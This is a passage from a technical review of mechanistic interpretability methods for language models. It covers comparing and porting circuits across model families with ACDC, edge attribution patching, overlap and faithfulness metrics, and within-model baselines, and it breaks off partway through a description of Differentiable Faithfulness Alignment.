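The clearest circuit is in Qwen2.5 3B. In path patching, head 20.12 had an effect of 0.149 on head 24.5 and 0.105 on head 24.7. Head 24.5 then contributes most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and 24.7 to a neuron that promotes "No".

Bhardia and colleagues also used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Along the two main directions, "Yes" and "No" prompts were mixed in the residual stream entering layer 24 but formed separate groups in the one entering layer 25. The researchers conclude that the two heads create the signal. Adding a vector along the main direction of either head's output shifted the model's preference between "Yes" and "No", and often reversed the answer.

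In Llama 3 8B, the groups were already separate at the input to layer 13, two layers before the top head. In Gemma 2 9B, they began to separate around layer 18, seven layers before the top head. Bhardia and colleagues infer that the top heads in these models amplify an existing signal and that the computation is spread over many heads. They conclude that the circuit is consistent within the Qwen family but does not transfer cleanly to Llama or Gemma.

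Bhardia and colleagues ran path patching only on the Qwen models, reasoning that no heads in Llama or Gemma stood out enough to serve as receivers. The published scores do not support this for Llama. Its top head scores 2.6 times as high as its second, the largest ratio among the six models, while the ratio in Qwen2.5 7B, where they did run path patching, is 1.7. By share of the top ten scores, Llama is the second most concentrated model. Only Gemma has a flat profile, and its scores are harder to interpret because its extra normalisation means that patching one head rescales its whole layer.

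The circuit is also less consistent within the Qwen family than the conclusion suggests:

- Qwen3 1.7B matches Qwen2.5 3B well. Head 15.9 affects both top heads, with effects of 0.246 and 0.153. The split into "Yes" and "No" routes is less clear, because the largest contributor to the "No" neuron is 17.9, which is neither of the top heads.
- In Qwen2.5 7B, the strongest published edge is only 0.062 and runs from 18.4 to 19.23, bypassing the top head. The strongest edge into the top head comes from layer 0, not from a head a few layers earlier.
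- In Qwen3 4B, no published edge involves the top head, 22.5. The edges start or end at 22.6 or at later heads, and the largest is 0.019. This may be a labelling error, but the edges are tiny in any case.

The PCA evidence is weaker than the path patching evidence. The first two principal components can miss a signal that varies less than other information in the residual stream, so the answer could be present even when the groups are mixed. A classifier trained on the whole vector would be a better test. Every prompt also asks whether the first number is greater, so the first number is greater exactly when the correct answer is "Yes". Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest pairing "bigger" with "smaller" in questions about animals to cancel out irrelevant preferences. Here, adding questions with "<" would show whether head 24.5 carries the result of the comparison or just the answer.

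Other differences between the models could explain part of the result. The Llama and Gemma models are instruction-tuned and larger than the Qwen models, and Llama's tokenizer encodes the first three digits of each number as one token. Comparing base models of similar size would remove two of these differences.

The study shows that six models with nearly equal accuracy differ in how much any single head restores the answer, and that two Qwen models share a pattern in which one earlier head feeds two later ones. The early separation in Llama and Gemma is a reason to suspect a different mechanism, but it doesn't count as a failed port because nobody tested the connections there. In Llama, the obvious next experiment is path patching from every earlier head into the query, key and value of head 15.4. In Gemma, the experiment would need a larger set of heads as receivers, with the normalisation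 held fixed.

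## How is automated circuit discovery rerun, and how are two circuits compared?

Path patching by hand works when a few heads stand out as receivers. When none do, as in Gemma 2 9B on number comparison, a researcher can use an algorithm to score every connection in the target model, then compare the resulting circuit with the source model's. Rerunning the algorithm mostly takes computing time. Comparing the circuits is harder because they have no components in common.

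### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the backward search from the logits. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), treats heads and MLP blocks as the nodes of a graph and works from the output towards the input:

1. Take a component and one of the edges leading into it.
2. Replace what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt.
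3. Drop the edge permanently if the replacement makes too little difference to the model's predictions.
4. Repeat for the other edges into that component, then move back to the next component.

The test in step 3 is:

D(M ‖ H without e) − D(M ‖ H) < τ

M is the intact model, and H is the graph that remains when the algorithm reaches edge e. D is the KL divergence, which measures how far H's predictions are from M's, and τ is a threshold the researcher sets. H shrinks during the search, so the order of testing can matter, as it did in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments. Their default order runs from higher- to lower-numbered heads, although head numbers are arbitrary.

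The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a different rule, which drops an edge if removing it changes a task metric by less than τ in either direction. This rule keeps an edge whose removal improves the metric by τ or more, whereas the original rule drops any edge whose removal brings the predictions closer to the intact model's. Two studies that both report using ACDC can therefore have applied different tests.

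On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. ACDC did less well on IOI. It missed the negative name-movers when Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the metric, and found them only at very small thresholds when they used KL divergence. If a target circuit lacks negative heads, ACDC may have missed them.

ACDC needs about one run over the prompts for each edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and 156 components. If the number of edges grows with the square of the number of components, Qwen3 4B, with 1,188 components, would have nearly two million edges.

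### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this cost by estimating every edge's effect at once. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the edge from component u to component v as:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

Here z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. L is the loss, for example the negative logit difference, and ∇_v L is its gradient with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the model has. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

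EAP estimates patching effects poorly. On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were about twice as large as those effects. EAP still recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) attributes this to the fact that ranking the edges correctly matters more than estimating the size of each effect accurately.

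The most serious error occurs where the gradient is zero even though patching the edge has a large effect. Suppose an edge's activation z is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference equals z up to a maximum of 1. Patching the edge lowers the logit difference from 1 to 0, but EAP gives the edge a score of zero because a small change in z at 3 has no effect. The same problem rules out KL divergence from the intact model as the loss, because it is at its minimum before anything is patched, so every gradient is zero.

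EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced, averages the gradient over m points between the two prompts:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

Here s and s′ are the input vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts. For the single activation in the example, with m = 5, the method takes the gradient at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 1 at 0.6 and 0 at the other points, so it averages 0.2 and the estimated change is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. This is less than the true change of 1, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant. Using five points makes the method about five times slower than EAP.

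In tests on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG improved on EAP most for subject-verb agreement. EAP missed the edge from the input to the first MLP block, and its circuits recovered none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 edges. EAP-IG gave that edge a high score. On IOI, however, the faithfulness of both methods' circuits levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits that used real patching scores quickly passed 0.8. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then running ACDC on the edges it keeps, which improved on EAP alone in the documentation task.

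Other methods can also handle large models. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) uses gradient descent to choose which edges to keep, and applies this method to CodeLlama-13B. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Edge Pruning's GPT-2 circuits need less than half as many edges as those from ACDC or EAP for the same faithfulness. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient in EAP with another backward signal, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses RelP as a drop-in substitute for integrated gradients. Since two methods can return quite different circuits even for one model, a port should use the same method on both models.

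### Settings to hold fixed

The metric should mean the same thing in both models. KL divergence is computed over the whole vocabulary, which changes with the tokenizer, so a threshold τ chosen for the source model doesn't have the same meaning in the target model. The logit difference between two matched answers is easier to compare.

The researcher should also use the same ablation as the source study, both when running the search algorithm and when testing the circuit it finds. If the source study used mean ablation, the researcher needs to compute the new model's mean activations over the same kind of prompts.

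A small sample of prompts gives noisy scores. Li and Subramani used 1,000 prompts per task to find circuits in each of five models from three families, and 200 separate prompts to test them.

Researchers set circuit size as a share of the model's components, trying 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. A 10% circuit has about 23 components in Gemma 2 2B and 119 in Qwen3 4B, whereas a fixed count of 50 components would be 21% of the Gemma model and 4% of the Qwen model. Shares of edges are less comparable between models, because the number of edges in a model with grouped-query attention depends on how the software represents the shared keys and values. Researchers should also report the circuit's size after removing dead ends. On subject-verb agreement, this step shrank one EAP circuit from 1,000 edges to 807 and eliminated those of 100 and 200 edges entirely.

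### Why edge overlap is undefined between models

Within one model, researchers often compare two circuits A and B with the Jaccard index, the share of all their edges that the circuits have in common:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

An edge from head 9.6 to the logits in GPT-2 small has no predefined counterpart in Llama, so circuits from the two models share no edges until the researcher decides which components count as the same. The researcher might match components by role, relative depth or similar activations, or learn the matching from data, as *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does.

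The index depends on whether heads are matched one-to-one or grouped by role. Suppose one circuit consists of three name-movers and the other of six. If each head can have only one partner, the index is at most 3/6 = 0.5. If all name-movers count as a single item, it is 1. With one-to-one matching, the index cannot exceed the size of the smaller circuit divided by the size of the larger.

Interpreting the index also requires knowing its value for random sets. Two random sets of n and K items from a total of N share nK/N items on average. In GPT-2 small, two random sets of 50 components share about 16, which gives an index of about 0.19. Two random sets of 325 edges, or 1% of the total, share about three, which gives an index of 0.005. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes such random draws, to test whether an overlap is larger than expected by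 chance.

That test works across two models only if the researcher fixes the pairing without looking at the circuits. Otherwise, they should repeat the whole matching procedure on random circuits. A circuit for an unrelated task is a useful second baseline, because Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks in the same model had an average index of 0.56.

### What to compare instead

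Some comparisons don't require a partner for every edge.

Overlap of functional roles is the set of roles, and connections between roles, that appear in both circuits. This measure is the closest to the original hypothesis, but the researcher must first establish each role with the tests for signatures, effects and connections.

A depth profile gives the share of the circuit at or below each relative depth, so it can be used to compare a 12-layer model with a 36-layer one. Li and Subramani found most circuit components in the later layers, but EAP-IG drew more from early layers than RelP did, so the profile partly depends on the discovery method.

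The share of MLP blocks in a circuit shows whether the algorithm attributes the task mainly to attention or to MLPs. The researcher should compare it with the share in the whole model. In Llama 3.2 3B, MLP blocks make up about 4% of the model's components but up to 41% of a circuit. In the two Gemma 2 models, they made up 93.5% and 98.5% of EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit with 10% of the model's components (23) can consist entirely of MLP blocks and include none of the attention heads that a hypothesis like IOI describes.

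A faithfulness curve plots faithfulness against circuit size. It shows how many components each model needs to reach a given faithfulness, which a single score at one size may not show.

In the following invented example, a researcher compares 5% circuits for IOI.

| Measure | Source model | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| Components in the model | 156 | 408 |
| Components in the 5% circuit | 8 | 20 |
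| Faithfulness at 5% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Faithfulness at 2% | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Repeat-detecting heads | 2 | 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 2 | 0 |
| Name-movers | 3 | 4 |
| MLP blocks | 1 (13% of circuit, 8% of model) | 14 (70% of circuit, 6% of model) |
| Median relative depth | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The circuits are equally faithful at 5%, but they suggest different mechanisms. The target circuit has no S-inhibition heads and consists mostly of MLP blocks in earlier layers. MLP blocks may steer the name-movers in the target model, or the algorithm may have missed the S-inhibition heads. To test this, the researcher can search for heads with the S-inhibition signature and patch their paths to the name-movers. Until then, the score of 0.85 supports the claim that a small circuit is enough, but not the claim about how the name-movers get their information.

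### MIB's two summary scores

Mueller and colleagues reduce the faithfulness curve to two numbers. If f(C_k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share k of the model's edges, then:

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Both integrals run from k = 0 to k = 1. The benchmark approximates them by measuring f at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% and joining the points with straight lines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that the benchmark counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, so circuits made of components and circuits made of edges have their sizes on the same scale.

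CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits whose components help the model give the right answer, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far a circuit is from the model's own strength of preference, so 0 is best. Suppose a circuit scores f = 1.2 at every size below the whole model. Its CPR is about 1.15, better than the 1.00 of a circuit that always matches the model, but its CMD is 0.15, worse than the matching circuit's 0. CMD is better suited to testing whether a hypothesis explains the model's behaviour.

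*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD can penalize a method for correctly finding negative components. These components have large absolute scores, so they enter the circuit early and lower f. This matters for IOI, where negative name-movers are part of the mechanism.

Both scores also depend mainly on large circuits. Sizes above 20% of the model make up 80% of the range of k, while sizes up to 2%, where a readable circuit would lie, make up 2%. Shao and colleagues report a CPR of 0.25 for random alignments on all six of their tasks. A circuit that recovers nothing until it includes the whole model would also score 0.25 on the benchmark's ten sizes, because that is the area under the line from f = 0 at 50% to f = 1 at 100%. A CPR of 0.25 is therefore effectively zero, and researchers porting a circuit should publish the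 curve along with the score.

### When overlap and faithfulness disagree

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* compared circuits for different tasks within GPT-2 small, so their components could be matched exactly. It ran each circuit on the other's task and measured faithfulness there. This cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with node overlap, but much of that comes from easy cases, since circuits with almost no overlap rarely work on each other's tasks.

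Moderate overlap did not reliably predict how well one task's circuit worked on another task. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category (e.g. diamonds are gems) had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit achieved only 0.2 on categories. The category circuit is much larger, which probably helps it on other tasks, and a symmetric measure like the Jaccard index can't capture that difference in size.

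An EAP circuit can contain most of a hand-found circuit and still have low faithfulness. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the manual IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. For Greater-Than, the equivalent circuit had a faithfulness of 51%. Some edges matter far more than others, so a circuit with nearly all the right components can fail because it lacks one crucial edge. High overlap is even weaker evidence when the circuits come from different models, because it is uncertain which components correspond.

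### How ablation choices change faithfulness

Faithfulness is also an imperfect measure, because the score depends on how the ablation is done. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%. At the token positions named in the hypothesis, ablating edges instead of whole components raised the median score well above 100%. Other combinations of choices gave scores below 0%. Substituting activations from a single prompt gave lower scores than substituting a mean, and ablating at all token positions lowered them further.

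Even small details changed the scores. They rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and they were higher when Miller and colleagues averaged each prompt's percentage instead of taking the percentage of the averages. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One edge in this model carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. The edge is therefore unnecessary if ablation substitutes the value from another prompt, but necessary if ablation sets the value to zero, because that deletes the position information. When the reference circuit was defined using the same type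 of ablation as the algorithms, all three algorithms tested, including ACDC, recovered it perfectly.

The same ablation can also test different things in different model families. Zeroing the input removes both the word and its position in GPT-2, but only the word in Pythia, because the two models handle position differently. Substituting values from a matched prompt avoids this mismatch.

Some conclusions hold under a different method even when individual scores change. For example, Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation, and their main findings held.

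### The cross-architecture coefficients

*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) reports the similarity of circuits in different model families as a Jaccard index over edges. The edges connect sparse features that transcoders, networks similar to sparse autoencoders, extract from the MLP blocks. Between GPT-2 and Llama, the index is 0.68 for modular arithmetic (the remainder when a sum is divided by 113), 0.49 for factual questions and 0.38 for WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles.

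The comparison therefore depends entirely on how the researchers paired features from different models, and they say only that they used activation correlations. They do not say how strong a correlation had to be, whether a feature could have several partners, or how they lined up text across tokenizers. They also report no chance level or confidence intervals. With thousands of candidates, most features will correlate to some extent with at least one by chance.

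The paper's edge counts are hard to reconcile with one-to-one matching. The table gives the highest possible index for the circuits it lists. The comparison between families uses the largest GPT-2 circuit and the Llama-7B circuit.

| Models | Task | Reported | Edges in each circuit | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Llama | Modular arithmetic | 0.68 | 623 and 3,412 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 and Llama | Factual questions | 0.49 | no GPT-2 circuit listed | unknown |
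| GPT-2 and Llama | WinoGrande | 0.38 | 4,521 and 9,123 | 0.50 |
| Llama-7B and Llama-70B | Modular arithmetic | 0.82 | 3,412 and 8,923 | 0.38 |
| Llama-7B and Llama-70B | Factual questions | 0.74 | 4,891 and 9,234 | 0.53 |

Three of the reported values exceed the maximum. Uddin and colleagues list no arithmetic circuit for GPT-2 Large, but that circuit would need at least 2,320 edges, nearly four times as many as GPT-2 Medium's, to reach 0.68 against Llama-7B. More likely, several edges in the larger model could match one edge in the smaller model and were counted as one. If so, the coefficient depends on how much merging the procedure allowed.

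It is also unclear whether GPT-2 Small can do the arithmetic. Uddin and colleagues score a circuit by dividing its accuracy by the full model's. They report a score of 0.97 for GPT-2 Small but don't give the full model's accuracy. If the model does as badly on this task as on ordinary addition, it has almost no accuracy for the circuit to preserve. The method leaves out attention heads, which are central to working out whom a pronoun refers to, and the transcoders fail to explain 15–20% of the variation in the activations.

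The coefficient is higher for arithmetic than for factual questions and pronoun puzzles. That order is a reasonable hypothesis to test, but it could also arise because chance overlap differs between tasks. The values can't support a claim that GPT-2 and Llama share 68% of an arithmetic circuit. To make them usable, Uddin and colleagues would need to publish the matching rule and the coefficients it gives for random circuits with the same number of edges in each layer.

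## How much do circuits vary within one model?

Rerunning a circuit-finding algorithm on new prompts, rewording the template or switching to another algorithm changes which components a circuit contains, even within one model. A difference between two models' circuits therefore means little unless it is larger than the differences within each model. For example, an overlap of 0.4 between the matched components of two models' circuits for the same task is weak evidence that the models work differently if circuits found within each model overlap about as little.

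### From prompt to prompt

Li and Subramani measured how much a circuit changes from one prompt to the next. For each prompt, they kept the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores. They defined the task circuit S as the components that appear in at least half of these single-prompt circuits, and then calculated how much of each single-prompt circuit S covers:

reuse = (1 / N) · Σ |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|, summed over the N prompts

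Here C_i is the circuit for prompt i. If the algorithm picked components at random, each one would appear in about 10% of the circuits, none would appear in half of them, and reuse would be zero.

The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. With EAP-IG scores, the median reuse across tasks and models was 88.6%, so most of the heads and MLP blocks that matter for one prompt also matter for another. When Li and Subramani built circuits from individual MLP neurons instead, the median fell to 3.9%. Circuits for two prompts of the same task in the same model then share few neurons, so a low overlap between two models would not be surprising.

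Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B were reused only slightly more than neurons, at an average of 17.3% compared with 9.4%. On IOI, removing the 256 features shared by at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. Part of the difference may be due to the number of features removed, since each prompt's own set had at least 1,000.

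### Between methods and between tasks

Li and Subramani also compared EAP-IG with RelP on the same model and task. The two methods' circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks, so the choice of algorithm changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. If a source study used one method and the port used the other, an overlap of about 0.2 would be normal even if the two models were identical.

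The 0.56 figure depends heavily on the Gemma 2 models. The average overlap between tasks, calculated from the set sizes that Li and Subramani publish, is about 0.8 in those models and about 0.35 to 0.43 in the Llama and Qwen models. A typical 10% circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 22 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and even two random sets of 22 blocks would have an index of about 0.73. The contrast is smaller with RelP, whose circuits for different tasks had an average index of about 0.38, still above 0.23.

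### Components that every task needs

A circuit can recur across prompts because it solves the task or because the model needs those components for everything. To distinguish these explanations, Li and Subramani measured how much accuracy each task lost when they removed its own circuit, and when they removed the other five tasks' circuits one at a time. The specificity gap is the first loss minus the average of the other five.

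| Unit | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Removing the component circuit for Boolean logic tends to harm addition about as much as removing the addition circuit does. Neuron circuits are much more specific, although removing the IOI neuron circuit had no effect on IOI accuracy.

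Some components recur across circuits, which weakens any claim that two models, or two tasks, share a circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which attended mainly to the start token. A researcher who matched components like these when porting a circuit would report a shared circuit without having found anything specific to the task. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the heads in their IOI circuit were also in the circuit for their coloured-objects task. Li and Subramani object that such overlap doesn't distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. This objection is weaker here because the comparison covers only heads, and because Merullo and colleagues also changed the answers on the coloured-objects task by intervening on the S-inhibition heads.

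A matched control may not show whether a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani drew their control components from outside each circuit, and removing EAP-IG circuits usually did more damage than removing the controls. But their addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B contains all 28 MLP blocks, so its control had none, and the extra damage may simply come from removing so many MLP blocks. A port should therefore also use the target model's circuit for an unrelated task as a control. If removing the addition circuit harms IOI as much as removing the supposed IOI circuit does, the port has not found an IOI mechanism.

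### Between variants of one task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether a circuit survives a change in the form of the task. They used IOI, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) and entity binding (answering a question about one box, given which object is in which box). They wrote 32 variants that keep each task's rule but change the wording, the number of items or the kind of label. They tested GPT-2 small and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each only on tasks it could do reasonably well.

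For each variant, they found a circuit with EAP-IG and then ran it on the prompts of related variants. The circuit for variant i fails to transfer to variant j if:

f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j) > noise floor

Here f is faithfulness, C_i and C_j are the two circuits, and D_j is the set of test prompts for variant j. The noise floor comes from resampling the test prompts.

| Task | Pairs of variants | Both ways | One way only | Neither way |
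|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplies 101 of the 136 pairs. These pairs are also far from independent, because eight variants that differ only in the position of the requested object produce 28 pairs per model. In Qwen, the circuit for the first position had a faithfulness of 0.93 on first-position prompts but only 0.27 on eighth-position prompts.

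In GPT-2 small, the source model for the IOI hypothesis, none of the seven IOI pairs transferred both ways. The variants included a different order of names, a passive sentence and a version with three people. GPT-2 small is only 61% accurate with three people, so some of the failed transfers may reflect poor task performance. Llama scored 100% on every IOI variant, but only one of its seven pairs transferred both ways.

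A single faithful circuit can also combine two mechanisms. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had 0.12 on addition. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG on an equal mixture of both kinds of prompt. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition, the same as the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, against 0.60 for the entity-binding circuit. Almost all of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. If tokenizer filtering leaves two models with different mixtures of prompts, their circuits may therefore differ even if the models handle each kind of prompt the same way.

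Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their attribution scores before looking for circuits. Grouping mostly separated the two variants in all seven pairs that did not transfer in either direction, but the resulting circuits separated them clearly in only four of those pairs, and random groups showed some separation in two. For the other 129 pairs, grouping was not consistently better than random. Grouping can suggest where a prompt set needs splitting, but the researcher still has to test the split.

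### Different edges, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports much more agreement between circuits. The researchers held a copying task fixed and changed only how common its words were in the training data. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model must produce the target. They ran ACDC on five Pythia models, using four frequency bands and a mixture weighted by natural frequency. They drew three fresh prompt sets for each condition, which gave 75 circuits.

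In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands differed only slightly more than circuits from the same band. The average Jaccard index was 0.366 for two circuits from different bands and 0.385 for two from the same band, so nearly all of the difference came from repeating the search. Only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three runs for a band. But a circuit found on one prompt set was about as accurate on another set from the same band, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models.

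Edges found for only one band were useful for all of them. Adding these edges to the core shared by all five conditions raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band. The edges had no effect on their own.

A looser core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70M. The stricter core of edges found in all five reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. A component missing from one run may therefore still belong to the mechanism, so the components found in most runs are a better basis for a port than only those found in every run. In Pythia-1.4B, the stricter core still includes all 25 heads with the usual induction attention pattern, which one would expect to be involved in copying.

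How researchers test a circuit can hide these differences. Accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points when the test kept every outgoing edge of each component in the strict core, instead of only the selected edges. This restores connections that neither search selected, so two circuits with different edges can both look almost complete.

The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised table after another. In the six models where ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21 on average, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated runs on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

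### How both findings can be right

One study changed how common the copied word was, which leaves the copying operation the same. The other changed which box the question asked about, and answering for the eighth box may require a different method than answering for the first. The studies agree where they overlap, since sequence completion is also a copying task and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions.

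The two papers also measure success differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mostly reports accuracy, which stays the same as long as the right answer has the highest score. Rai and colleagues use faithfulness based on the logit difference. If the right answer leads by 4.0 in the full model and by 0.5 in a circuit, the circuit still gets the answer right, but its faithfulness is only about 0.13 (assuming the empty circuit scores zero).

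Transfer in only one direction is hard to interpret. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two bands of rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands reached 71.7% on the rarer ones. The researchers attribute the difference to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger. Under the test used by Rai and colleagues, this result might have counted as one-way transfer. Their own one-way cases may mean that one mechanism includes the other or that the two partly overlap. The seven pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are better evidence of different mechanisms.

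Edge overlap doesn't settle whether two circuits do the same computation either. The median overlap was 0.45 for those seven pairs, 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, and 0.55 for one-way pairs. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands overlapped even less, yet they seemed to do the same computation. The two studies used different algorithms and circuit sizes, so their values are not directly comparable, but no single cut-off would have given the right answer in both.

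### When several explanations fit

Some of this variation may remain no matter how carefully researchers search for circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a result by Méloux and colleagues (2025), who trained small networks on Boolean functions and listed every valid explanation of their behaviour. They found several circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network in causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with network size. Researchers cannot make such a list for a language model, but the Pythia results suggest that language models have the same problem.

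A researcher may find circuit A in the source model and circuit B in the target model, even though each model contains both. Before concluding from a failed match that the models differ, the researcher should look for A's roles and connections in the target and for B's in the source.

### Measuring the baseline

The within-model baseline needs the same similarity measure as the comparison between models, including the rule for matching heads between models. Because that rule makes mistakes, the researcher should also use it to compare two circuits from the same model, as if the second came from an unfamiliar model.

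1. Split the prompts into random halves, find a circuit on each half and compare the two. Repeat this with new splits to get a range. A half-size set gives noisier scores, so use sets of the same size when comparing the models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends at least three independent runs, and five for models with a billion parameters or more.
2. Find circuits on two or more templates for the same task. Run each circuit on the other's prompts as well, because overlap alone doesn't show whether the circuits are interchangeable.
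3. Run a second discovery method on the same prompts.
4. Find a circuit for an unrelated task with the original method.
5. Draw random sets with the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the circuits, and put them through the same matching rule.

The right baseline row depends on what changed along with the model. If the prompts and method stayed the same, the right comparison is the split halves. If the tokenizer forced a new template, the right comparison is different templates. If the method changed as well, the researcher needs a baseline that changes both the template and the method.

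The numbers below are invented to illustrate the procedure. Each is the average overlap between two circuits from the same model, with the range over repeated runs in brackets.

| Comparison within one model | Source model | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| Split halves | 0.78 (0.71–0.84) | 0.72 (0.64–0.79) |
| Different templates | 0.55 (0.44–0.66) | 0.51 (0.40–0.63) |
| Different methods | 0.34 (0.28–0.41) | 0.30 (0.23–0.38) |
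| Different tasks | 0.42 (0.35–0.50) | 0.40 (0.31–0.49) |
| Random sets | 0.11 (0.06–0.17) | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) |

Suppose the target's tokenizer required a new template, and the circuits from the two models have an overlap of 0.48. This is not yet evidence that the models differ, even though the overlap is clearly lower than between split halves, because changing the template within either model can produce the same value. It is also little evidence that the models share a mechanism, because 0.48 is within the range for unrelated tasks.

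The researcher then reruns the source model on the new template, and the overlap between the models rises to 0.60. Only the model differs now, so the split halves are the right baseline. The overlap is below the lowest split-half result for either model (0.64), which suggests a real difference in structure, but it is well above the range for unrelated tasks.

The researcher tests the target circuit again without the components that have no counterpart in the source circuit, to see whether the structural difference matters. If faithfulness falls only from 0.86 to 0.83, the unmatched components add little, and the next step is to test the roles and connections of the matched ones. If it falls to 0.40, the target model relies on something that the source hypothesis doesn't describe.

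## Can a circuit in one model predict the circuit in another?

All the comparisons above require searching for the circuit in the target model. Shao and colleagues propose Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment (DFA), a method meant to avoid that search. It uses importance scores for the source model's components to predict which of the target model's components matter for the same task. If this worked across families, a researcher could find candidate components in a large new model by studying a small familiar one.

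### How DFA works

1. Score the source. Attribution patching, the method behind EAP, gives each head and MLP block in the source model an importance score for the task. These scores form a row vector s_S. Shao and colleagues tried three variants of the scoring. The results below come from the one that uses integrated gradients between the clean and corrupted inputs, unless stated otherwise.

2. Project the scores onto the target model with a learned matrix W, which has a row for each source component and a column for each target component:

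   ŝ_L = s_S W

3. Turn each projected score into a mask value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function:

   m_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−ŝ_j))

4. Run the target model with each component's activation set to a mixture of its clean and corrupted values:

   Ã_j = m_j · A_j(clean) + (1 − m_j) · A_j(corrupted)

5. Compute the loss:

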